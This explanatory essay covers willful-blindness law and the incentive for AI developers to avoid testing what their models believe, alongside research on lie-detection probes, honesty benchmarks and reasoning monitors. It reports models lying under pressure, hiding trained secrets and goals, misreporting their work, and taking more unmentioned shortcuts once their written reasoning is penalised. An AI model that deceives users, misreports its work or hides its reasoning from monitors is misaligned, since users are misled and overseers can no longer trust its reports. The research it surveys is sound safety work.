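# Willful blindness and the incentive for AI developers not to learn what their models believe

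## What is the worry about developers who choose not to learn what their models believe?

Many legal rules about false statements depend on what the speaker knew. Someone who knowingly repeats a falsehood may owe large damages, while someone who repeats it in good faith often owes none. These rules protect people who make honest mistakes, but they also give a speaker who suspects the truth a reason not to check. Courts have long addressed this problem through the doctrine of willful blindness, under which a person who believes that a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it may be treated as knowing it. Companies that build AI language models now have a similar incentive not to check. Their models make statements to very large numbers of people, and researchers have imperfect methods for testing whether those statements match what the model itself represents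 as true. Under some rules, a developer may be legally safer not using those methods.

In an invented example, a company runs a medical chatbot. A user who takes one prescription drug asks whether she can add a second. The chatbot wrongly tells her that the two are safe together, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Yet if the same question were worded neutrally, as in a pharmacy exam, the same model would repeatedly answer that the combination is dangerous. A probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity) would also indicate that the model represents "these drugs are safe together" as false, even while it produces that sentence. Perhaps training rewarded reassuring answers. Either check would have revealed the mismatch, but nobody at the company asked the neutral question or ran the probe.

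### What the injured user has to prove

Whether that matters depends on the degree of fault the law requires. In every row below, the user must also prove that the statement was false and that relying on it injured her.

| Degree of fault | What she must prove about the company | Does it help the company not to have looked? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing about its care or state of mind | No |
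| Negligence | A reasonably careful developer would have prevented the answer | Rarely; failing to test may be the careless act |
| Recklessness | It went ahead despite a serious risk that such answers were false | Depends on the court |
| Knowledge | It knew that the chatbot was calling the drugs safe, and that they were not | Yes |
| Intent | It wanted users to believe the falsehood | Yes |

American law has no single rule for false statements. For those that lead to physical harm, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of injury law, has one section on knowing falsehoods and another on careless ones. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the Supreme Court of California let a 13-year-old student pursue both kinds of claim. Four school districts had written glowing references for a former employee, allegedly knowing of sexual misconduct complaints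 against him. Another district hired him, and the student alleged that he then assaulted her. For the careless kind of claim, it is enough that the speaker failed to take reasonable care "in ascertaining the accuracy of the information", so the chatbot company's failure to test would be part of the case against it.

The section on knowing falsehoods covers a speaker who knows the statement is false, and also one who knows "that he has not the knowledge which he professes". A company that lets its chatbot talk like a pharmacist, while aware that nobody has checked the answers, might fit the second description even if it knows nothing about this pair of drugs. A court would first have to treat the chatbot's confident tone as the company's own claim to knowledge.

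The worry would be small if negligence claims were always available, but for speech they often are not. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe a case close to the drug example, in which a court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for depicting a deadly mushroom as edible. Other courts have allowed negligence claims over verifiable facts. By their account, courts have applied strict liability to published information only for aeronautical charts. That may be changing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan reports that a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that chatbots are products, which makes product liability claims possible, though he regards the question as unsettled.

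Of the standards in the table, recklessness is the least predictable. *Misrepresentation* (2021), a set of model jury instructions from Massachusetts, treats a defendant as reckless if it could easily have found out the truth and failed to do so, even if it believed what it said. The instruction covers only financial loss, so it would not compensate the user for the bleeding. Recklessness is much harder to prove in defamation law. A public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and Henderson and colleagues find that courts applying this standard have generally required specific knowledge of the particular claim, or willful blindness toward it.

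### Knowledge-based rules

Under a knowledge-based rule, liability, or a much heavier penalty, depends on whether the speaker or company knew that a statement was false. Suppose a second company sells a chatbot identical to the medical chatbot. The first company tests its chatbot in March, finds the mismatch, confirms with a pharmacist that the drugs are dangerous together, and schedules the repair for its summer release. The second company never tests its chatbot. In May, both chatbots give the same wrong answer, and a user of each is hospitalized.

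Under strict liability, both companies pay. Under negligence, both may pay, the first for its delay and the second for not testing. Under a rule that requires knowledge, only the first company pays. Its delay deserves blame, but its chatbot is at least going to improve, while the second company's users will keep getting the wrong answer until somebody complains. Henderson and colleagues write that where liability requires recklessness or worse, developers might try to escape it "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

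Every AI company knows that its models sometimes produce falsehoods. Henderson and colleagues expect that this general awareness may not be enough to make a company liable, whereas a company that knows its software regularly generates one particular false statement, and does nothing, may be. Copyright courts have drawn a similar line, asking whether a website knew of specific infringing files rather than of infringement somewhere on the site. If courts apply the same distinction to chatbots, a test that turns up the drug pair weakens the company's legal position by giving it specific knowledge. Correcting the answer can also weaken that position, because any new training examples the company writes to do so are evidence that it knew the model could give the wrong one. Courts could reduce the incentive not to learn by accepting general knowledge as sufficient for liability, but Henderson and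 colleagues treat that question as unresolved.

### Model belief, staff knowledge and company knowledge

"The model knew" and "the company knew" are claims about different facts and need different evidence, but it is easy to treat the first as if it established the second.

Model belief here means what a model represents as true, judged by its consistent answers when it has no reason to say otherwise, or by readings of its internal states. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a good method for ascribing beliefs to an AI system should identify beliefs that predict how the system behaves where it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations that cause the behavior. The paper calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. The chatbot's answer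 about the drugs was neither honest nor truthful. A model trained on incorrect pharmacology might have believed the same answer and so given it honestly.

The mismatch between the model's neutral answers about a drug and its reassuring one gives the company an easy way to tell that the reassuring answer needs checking. It doesn't prove that answer wrong, because the neutral answers could be the mistaken ones. But it is a sign that an error in the reassuring answer did not come from missing information, which would weaken the company's defense in court that the mistake was beyond the technology.

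Still, no court can hold the model liable, and Henderson and colleagues regard the search for an AI's state of mind as largely fruitless, so courts must look to people instead. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who says something she believes, although other staff know it is false. In the drug example, by contrast, the speaker is the model, and it has information that the engineers, doctors and managers behind it lack.

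Whether a company knows something is a legal conclusion drawn from facts about what its individual staff know, and the law has several ways to reach it. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, describes two. One attributes to the company what its "directing mind", roughly its top decision-makers, knows. The other, collective knowledge, adds together what different employees know. Suppose one engineer has seen the probe's reading, and a pharmacist knows the drugs interact badly but has never seen the chatbot's answer. On the collective view, the company may know something that neither of them knows. *Operational Agency* (2026) quotes a 1987 decision that approved this approach because corporations compartmentalize knowledge.

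The law can also treat a company as having constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonably careful person in the same position would have known. *Operational Agency* cites product cases in which courts treated sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, and argues for treating AI developers as knowing the risks that their training data reflects. If the chatbot's training text included the warning leaflet for either drug, that argument would largely close the gap between what the model believes and what the company is treated as knowing. It would also blur the difference between knowledge and negligence, so a court applying a strict knowledge requirement would probably resist it.

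Perrier goes further and proposes measuring what a company knows by how cheaply and reliably it could find out. For any procedure that might establish a fact, the score is

(1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost),

where the reference cost is a benchmark set for the context. The company's score is that of its best available procedure, and above some threshold the law would treat it as knowing. Perrier has in mind companies that search their own records with AI, but the formula carries over. If neutral questioning cost a tenth of the benchmark and erred one time in ten, the score would be 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82. A probe that cost twice the benchmark and erred 40% of the time would score 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2. (The figures are invented.) Under such a test a company could not gain by declining to run a cheap, reliable check. This is a proposal, though, and the doctrines that courts inherited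 start from what human beings in the company knew.

### Three ways of not learning

A developer can avoid learning about its model's beliefs in three ways, and they are not equally innocent.

A developer can decline to examine the model's internals. Interpretability, the set of methods for working out what a model represents or computes from its internal activity, takes specialist staff and access that mostly only the developer has. A developer could also deliberately make the model hard to examine. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted a system able to lie without being caught could build a "minimally interpretable system", perhaps one to which the notion of belief barely applies. They were writing about rules that punish dishonest models, but developers would have the same reason to prefer an opaque design under a knowledge-based rule.

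A developer can decline to run honesty evaluations, which test whether a model's statements match its own beliefs, while still testing the model extensively in other ways. The chatbot company might score its model on thousands of medical questions, publish an accuracy of 96%, and never check whether the model would contradict the other 4% of its answers under neutral questioning. An accuracy test that included the drug pair would have exposed the false answer, but it would not have shown that the model represented the truth all along.

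A developer can also look and not write down what it finds. For example, an engineer mentions the drug result in a hallway, and a manager suggests keeping it out of the tracking system. This differs from not looking because the staff now know. Under a knowledge-based rule, the user may have a valid claim and lack only the proof. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance system, describes this pattern in cyber insurance, where insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and the findings of investigations get buried to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is no reason why AI should be immune. Burying the findings also keeps other companies from learning from the incident.

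### Why written findings are costly

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can obtain the other's internal documents. An email reporting that the model "seems to know these drugs interact" would very likely be among the first things the injured user's lawyers asked for. It would help them show that the company knew of the danger, and might help them show what caused the harm.

Awareness matters even where compensation does not depend on it, because courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for conduct such as ignoring a known danger. The Restatement uses the phrase "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Ramakrishnan argues that moving to strict liability would therefore be at best a partial cure. The company would owe the user her hospital bills whatever it knew, but the email could still multiply the award, and juries may also award more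 for pain and suffering when a defendant looks culpable. Insurance can give companies another reason to avoid knowing. In *Randi W.*, the Supreme Court of California assumed that ordinary business insurance would cover negligent misrepresentation but not fraud, so if a document proves that the company knew, the company may have to pay the claim itself.

Records can also help a defendant. Adam Raine's estate is suing OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, and alleges that the company rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly, that the model passed, and that it published the scores. A developer deciding whether to test has to guess, before it knows the result, whether the record is more likely to help or hurt it in court. A clean result would be good evidence for the defense, but the drug result would be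 among the most damaging documents the company could have if it left the problem unfixed.

### Other reasons for not looking

A developer may have reasons other than avoiding liability for not investigating what its models believe. Interpreting a model's internals is slow and requires expertise that few people have. The science may also not be good enough to act on. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the models of the day, and far from guaranteed that anyone would ever develop tools for detecting dishonesty in arbitrary systems. A company might reasonably spend the same money on testing accuracy, which protects users whether or not the model believes what it says.

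Developers also have self-interested reasons, unrelated to the courts, not to learn what their models believe. Ramakrishnan attributes much of companies' reluctance to test dangerous products to the market, since bad findings invite reputational harm and public scrutiny. In his view, the prospect of lawsuits adds to this existing reluctance. He also warns against assuming that frontier AI companies are either wholly selfish or much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

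The reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, because the test is missing in every case. Some patterns would point to the legal reason. A company might cancel an inexpensive evaluation after its lawyers see the first results, probe its models freely for coding ability but never for medical honesty, or run the tests but ban written summaries. A company that has never had a working probe fits none of these patterns. The reason matters for willful blindness, which requires a deliberate step to avoid the truth. It also matters for reform, because changing the liability rule will do little for a developer whose real obstacle is an unreliable probe.

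## What can a developer find out about what its model believes?

A developer needs only a list of questions to start checking whether its chatbot contradicts its own beliefs. Looking inside the model is harder and the results are less settled, although they improved a good deal during 2026. How well these checks work matters to the legal worry, because a company that skips a test that doesn't work would have learned very little from it.

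### Asking with and without pressure

To tell a lie from an honest mistake, a tester needs to know what the model believes as well as what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, MASK, that records both. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a factual question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

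The tester first gives the model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate the fact, for instance a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil. The tester then asks about the same fact three times with no such pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two more questions approach the matter indirectly, to see whether the belief holds up. A second language model reads all the replies and records which answer, if any, each one commits to. A simple program does the comparing. Applied to the invented medical chatbot from the previous section, whose two drugs are in truth dangerous together, the scoring would work like this:

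| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | How MASK would score it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, every time | Dangerous | Honest and accurate |
| Dangerous, every time | Safe | A lie |
| Safe, every time | Safe | An honest mistake |
| Safe, every time | Dangerous | A lie, although the statement is true |
| Sometimes safe, sometimes dangerous | Safe | No belief, so no lie |

Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Many of the remaining replies were evasive, and none of the leading models was plainly honest more than 46% of the time. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). An accuracy score like the invented company's 96% is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

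Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The rates also don't show how often the models lied in ordinary use, because people wrote the prompts specifically to draw out lies. The method remains more useful than the scores. Its weak point is the automated scoring, which agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. An error rate of about one in seven is tolerable when comparing models across a whole benchmark, but a company that wanted to rely on a single result would need a person to read the replies.

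In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues published a stricter version in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research group FAR.AI. They asked models multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten neutral runs. They then added a hint pointing to a different letter, collected the cases where the model switched, and used them to test whether a probe can detect the switch.

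### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. A probe takes some of those numbers and returns a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe means finding values of w and b that give a high p for dishonest examples and a low p for honest ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

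*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Azaria and Mitchell and by Burns and colleagues, who found that models internally separate well-known true statements from false ones. Later researchers asked whether the same approach could detect a model's own false statements. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, at the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained a probe on pairs of examples in which a model states simple facts, once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. The trained probe scores each piece of a model's reply, and the reply's overall score is the average.

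Someone then has to choose the score above which a reply counts as a lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest replies. Researchers therefore often report the share of lies a probe detects at a fixed rate of false alarms, usually 1% or 2%. They also report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

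### How often probes are right

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2% of lies. They also report that another 2025 study, Liars' Bench, had already found that this kind of probe performed close to chance in many settings.

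Cooney and colleagues suspected that lie detectors look good because researchers test them on models that have just been told to lie. So they trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. One believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, but said it had no information about her gender when she asked. The Apollo probe had scored 0.85 on instructed lies for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it passes. On the trained secrets it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. A new probe that reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues concluded that existing lie detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

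That was in June 2026. By October, Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained larger probes, which read many layers and words at once, on about 153,000 examples of 28 kinds. They tested the probes on seven of the same secret-keeping models and one of their own. The ranking scores were between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, a little above 0.8 for the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at math. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had, so a reader could not have told which was lying. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

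Other recent results are weaker. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that make false statements while carrying out tasks. The probe's ranking score was high, at 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. It also read a different model from the one that made the statements. The researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through an open model whose internals they could see. An outsider may have no better option, but Google could read Gemini directly.

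*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the most worrying result for the medical chatbot. A detector that was nearly perfect on instructed lies flagged 9% of a smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of a larger model's. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle and does not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But nobody told the chatbot to lie about the drugs, so its false reassurance is more like the spontaneous lies, which the detector mostly missed.

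### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it. Cooney and colleagues gave the transcripts of their secret-keeping models to a judge model, which rated how likely each reply was to be a lie on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.82, well above that of either probe. Part of that lead arose because the researchers had kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the secret.

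When this kind of evidence exists, it is unusually plain. The model wrote "I do know the user is female" before telling the user that it had no information about her gender. A company worried about legal discovery might fear a sentence like that more than any probe score, because a jury can understand it without an expert's help.

The study *why do models task game* examined models that cut corners and misreport their work. It found that the reasoning before a misleading report often contains no plan to mislead. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether the misreporting reflects an intent to deceive or just a bad habit.

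Training can also remove the evidence without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the reasoning used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often by the end of the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

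If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, there were 126 at the end. The number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, so the number mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

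Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite similar accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that has such an accident loses evidence about its model without deciding to, and will probably not find out unless it compares the model's reasoning with its behavior. Probes avoid this problem because they can work without the written reasoning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues removed in their main tests. But training a model against a probe might teach it to evade the probe, and Cooney and colleagues say their experiments did not cover this possibility.

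### Asking the model to admit it

A tester can also ask the model whether its answer was true. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using a follow-up message meant to lift the pressure on the model, for example by taking it out of the role it had been playing. Its admissions and denials matched the MASK labels in 83.6% of cases. Some mismatches may have occurred because the model stayed in its role.

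Hollinsworth and colleagues used a subtler version. A model that denies lying may still have given some probability to the opposite reply, so they scored each case by

log p(admitting reply) − log p(denying reply).

Across the eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median ranking score of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the researchers' best probes. That is striking for a test that takes so little effort, especially as the researchers had trained these models to deny their goals. Probes did better in other tests, in which agents secretly worked on a task their user had not requested.

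Cooney and colleagues propose rewarding a model during training for confessing when asked whether it lied. But confessions can be wrong, and when the researchers built training examples for their probe, they had to discard cases in which a model said it had lied when it had been honest. The Gemini run also suggests that rewarding or penalizing a model for what it reports may change its reports more than its conduct.

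### Whether any of this measures belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann and others have questioned whether lie detectors for language models measure what their builders say they do. One concern is that a probe learns whatever separates its honest examples from its dishonest ones, which may not be belief. Honest replies, for instance, usually also follow instructions, so a probe may detect that instead.

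Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes respond to correctness or to instruction-following. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The probe then compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly every earlier probe did worse than chance on such pairs, and one had a ranking score of 0.03, meaning it almost always ranked the wrong answer above the right one. If a company instructed its medical chatbot to be reassuring, a probe like that might rate false reassurance as honest because it followed the instruction.

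To fix this problem, the researchers added training examples in which the instruction demands the wrong answer, so that a probe could no longer score well by detecting obedience instead of truth. The resulting probe was perfect on the bracket test and on two others like it. It also scored 0.976 on a harder test, in which models played characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians and the probe had to separate true statements from the character's false ones. These results are good evidence that better examples help, but they don't show that the probe no longer confuses truth with anything else. On one model, an older probe passed all three of the earlier tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the role-playing test, so something other than obedience was causing its errors.

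A model may also have no stable belief to find, because language models can play many characters, and the characters disagree. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with users of the free version. When business customers asked about the hidden goal, the researchers' probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When free users asked the same question, it flagged 2% of the denials, the same as its false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the character free users meet might be said to believe it has no such goal. If so, the question of what the model believes has no single answer unless one specifies the character.

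Ren and colleagues reply that a useful notion of belief doesn't need to settle whether models believe things as people do. A model that represents Paris as the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when someone wants to drive to the capital. Their test looks for this consistency, which becomes more common as models get larger. When it is missing, they record no belief and don't accuse the model of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues deal with the characters by choosing one, the ordinary helpful assistant, and counting anything that contradicts its settled answers as a lie. Their practical reason is that a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to the same content whatever role produced it.

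That seems the right choice for a developer, since it generally sells the ordinary assistant. The objection remains serious for hidden goals, because Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that the models in most earlier experiments held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some of those models may only have learned to recite a denial. The objection is much weaker for textbook facts. If a model says ten times out of ten that two drugs are dangerous together, then tells a nervous user that they are safe, the company needs to explain the inconsistency under any theory of belief.

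### What the checks cost and how far to trust them

| Method | What the developer has to supply | Where it is least reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questioning | About five extra questions per fact, and a second model to read the replies | Facts on which the model's answers vary |
| Probe | Access to the model's internals, labeled examples, and a new probe for each model | Spontaneous lies, and lies that are rare |
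| Reading written reasoning | A capable second model to read every transcript | Models that leave the deception out of their reasoning |
| Asking for an admission | One follow-up question | Models that stay in a role or confess falsely |

The main work in a test like MASK is writing it. Ren and colleagues found that automatically generated pressure prompts were poor, so they trained contributors, made them pass a quiz and had reviewers check their work. Probes need specialists to set up but take little compute to run. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that comparable monitors that read text take orders of magnitude more. They have also released their examples and probes, which reduces the setup work for everyone else.

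False alarms are a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose the medical chatbot gives a million answers a day and contradicts its own belief in 1,000 of them. A probe that catches 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 732 of those, along with 9,990 honest answers, so fewer than 7% of its flags would be correct. The company could then ask the model the 10,722 flagged questions again in neutral terms. If that second check confirmed 90% of the real contradictions and 10% of the false alarms, about 1,660 answers would remain, about 40% of them real contradictions. (The volumes and the second check's error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.) A pharmacist could review that many answers, but not every day.

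So a developer with no particular suspicion has to search with imperfect tools, which takes a good deal of staff time. But if one of its engineers has already heard about the drug problem, the developer can ask the model that one question in neutral terms as many times as it likes, for almost nothing, and have a fairly clear answer the same afternoon.

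## When does the law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

Suppose an engineer hears that a model gave a dangerous answer, could check it in an afternoon, and decides not to. Judges know this situation well, mostly from the trials of drug couriers. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, finds that every version of the doctrine involves suspicion and deliberate avoidance. But courts disagree about how strong the suspicion must be and what counts as avoidance, and those details decide many cases.

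### The early cases

English judges were treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge by the 1860s. In *Regina v. Sleep* (1861), a court quashed the conviction of a man who possessed government copper, because the jury had found neither that he knew it bore the government's mark nor that he had willfully abstained from finding out. Another English example is an innkeeper who believes his guests are gambling in the back room and arranges never to go in.

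The U.S. Supreme Court came close to the doctrine in *Spurr v. United States* (1899). The defendant, a bank president, had certified four checks for merchants whose account was overdrawn. A bank that certifies a check guarantees that the account has enough money to cover it, and a federal statute made it a crime for a bank officer to willfully certify a check that the account could not cover. The Court remarked that a jury could presume a guilty purpose if an officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of the state of the account or is grossly indifferent to his duty to find out.

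Spurr won a new trial because the judge had not properly explained to the jury that the crime had to be willful, so that remark did not decide the case. Spurr said in his defense that he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk every time and was always told that the account was good.

### *United States v. Jewell*

Judge Browning gave the leading American statement of the willful blindness doctrine in *United States v. Jewell* (1976), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

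Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana when a stranger called Ray offered to sell them marijuana. They declined, and he offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused, later testifying that "it didn't sound right to me." Jewell took the job, and at the border a customs agent found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space that he could not explain and did not investigate.

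The statutes punished people who "knowingly" imported or possessed the drug. Jewell wanted the judge to tell the jury that it must acquit him unless he actually knew about the marijuana. The judge refused and said the jury could also convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of. He also argued that drug traffickers would exploit a rule requiring positive knowledge, because many couriers can truthfully testify that they don't know for certain what they are carrying.

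Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge and later a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He accepted that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell, but he thought this instruction was inadequate because it did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. For example, a child whose mother gives him a wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, and that decision is innocent unless he has reason to think the package contains drugs. The instruction also failed to tell jurors to acquit if Jewell actually believed the car contained no drugs. Kennedy's most basic objection was that the statute required knowledge. He wrote that judges could not substitute another state of mind, even an equally blameworthy one.

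Browning conceded that the jury should have heard the first two points more directly, but he found no error serious enough to reverse the conviction. Kennedy has since won on both points in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*. It requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the truth, and it rules out a finding of knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish". Kennedy lost the argument that judges have no power to replace knowledge with something else, and he was still objecting 35 years later.

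### The Model Penal Code's "high probability"

Both sides in *Jewell* relied on the Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws that the American Law Institute wrote for legislatures to adopt. Under section 2.02(7), when a crime requires knowledge of a fact, a person has that knowledge if he is "aware of a high probability" that the fact is so, unless he actually believes it is not. The section covers existing facts, such as what is in a car, but not the results of a person's conduct, which have not yet happened when he acts.

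The drafters of the Model Penal Code wrote section 2.02(7) to deal with willful blindness, but Simons thinks it is highly misleading to call the section a version of that doctrine, because it doesn't require the defendant to avoid learning the truth. Suppose a courier thinks it 90% likely that his car contains drugs, searches it, finds nothing and remains just as suspicious. If the drugs are there, the Code treats him as knowing about them, even though he did his best to find out. A second courier thinks the chance is 40% and asks the owner to weld the trunk shut so that he can't look inside. He has avoided the truth, but he probably falls outside the section.

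The Model Penal Code doesn't give a figure for the "high probability" a person must be aware of to count as knowing a fact. Simons infers that the drafters meant more than 50% and perhaps a good deal more. The Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial" risk, so a high probability must be greater than that. He doubts that most courts using the phrase realize how demanding the drafters probably meant it to be.

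Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, object that a high-probability test misses people who seem willfully ignorant. They imagine a stranger who offers two American tourists $100 each to deliver a pair of suitcases and assures them that one is empty, but doesn't say which. If each tourist takes one, each has at most an even chance of carrying contraband. If nine out of ten suitcases were empty, the chance would fall to 10%, but the tourists would have exactly the same reason for not opening them.

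### *Global-Tech v. SEB*

The Supreme Court did not squarely adopt willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge until *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had invented a home deep fryer whose outside stayed cool, and it obtained an American patent in 1991. In 1997, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent marking, and copied everything except the cosmetic features.

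Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer would infringe anyone's patent, but did not tell him that it had copied the design from SEB. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling the fryers to Sunbeam that month, August 1997, and Sunbeam undercut SEB's prices. SEB sued Sunbeam the following March. Pentalpha learned of the lawsuit in April and then sold the fryers to two more companies.

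SEB later sued Pentalpha as well, for inducing the other companies to infringe its patent, and a jury found for SEB. Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent until April 1998. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that Pentalpha could be liable without that knowledge because it had deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent.

The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, but that willful blindness can substitute for that knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

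Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, explained why recklessness and negligence fall short. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing, like a manufacturer that thought a rival's fryer might well be patented but sold a copy without giving the matter more attention. A negligent defendant should have known of the risk but did not, like a manufacturer that never thought about patents at all. A willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". The Federal Circuit's test was too loose because a known risk may be well below a high probability, and a person can be indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid the truth.

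Pentalpha lost anyway. It had done market research on a fryer whose sales were growing, and it would hardly have copied nearly the whole machine unless it thought the technology was valuable. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no American patent markings, so he had no reason to think an unmarked fryer bought in Hong Kong was unpatented in the United States. The Court gave most weight to his decision not to tell the attorney that the design was copied. It could see no motive for this except to let the company deny knowledge later. When asked at trial whether the attorney would have done better had he known about SEB's design, Sham said only that a patent search is not an "easy job".

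Kennedy, by now on the Supreme Court, was the sole dissenter. He wrote that a person can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not, and that such a person does not know it infringes. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because juries nearly always have to infer knowledge from conduct, and this jury might have inferred it from the copying and the silence.

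Kennedy added that even if equal blame could justify substituting willful blindness for knowledge in criminal law, patent law exists to promote progress, not to punish. Alito replied that promoting progress hardly requires protecting people who deliberately remain ignorant of patents. Kennedy was also troubled that the Court seemed to be approving the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a civil case and without input from criminal defense lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* also concludes that the decision could set the standard for all of those crimes.

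### Avoiding knowledge and failing to ask

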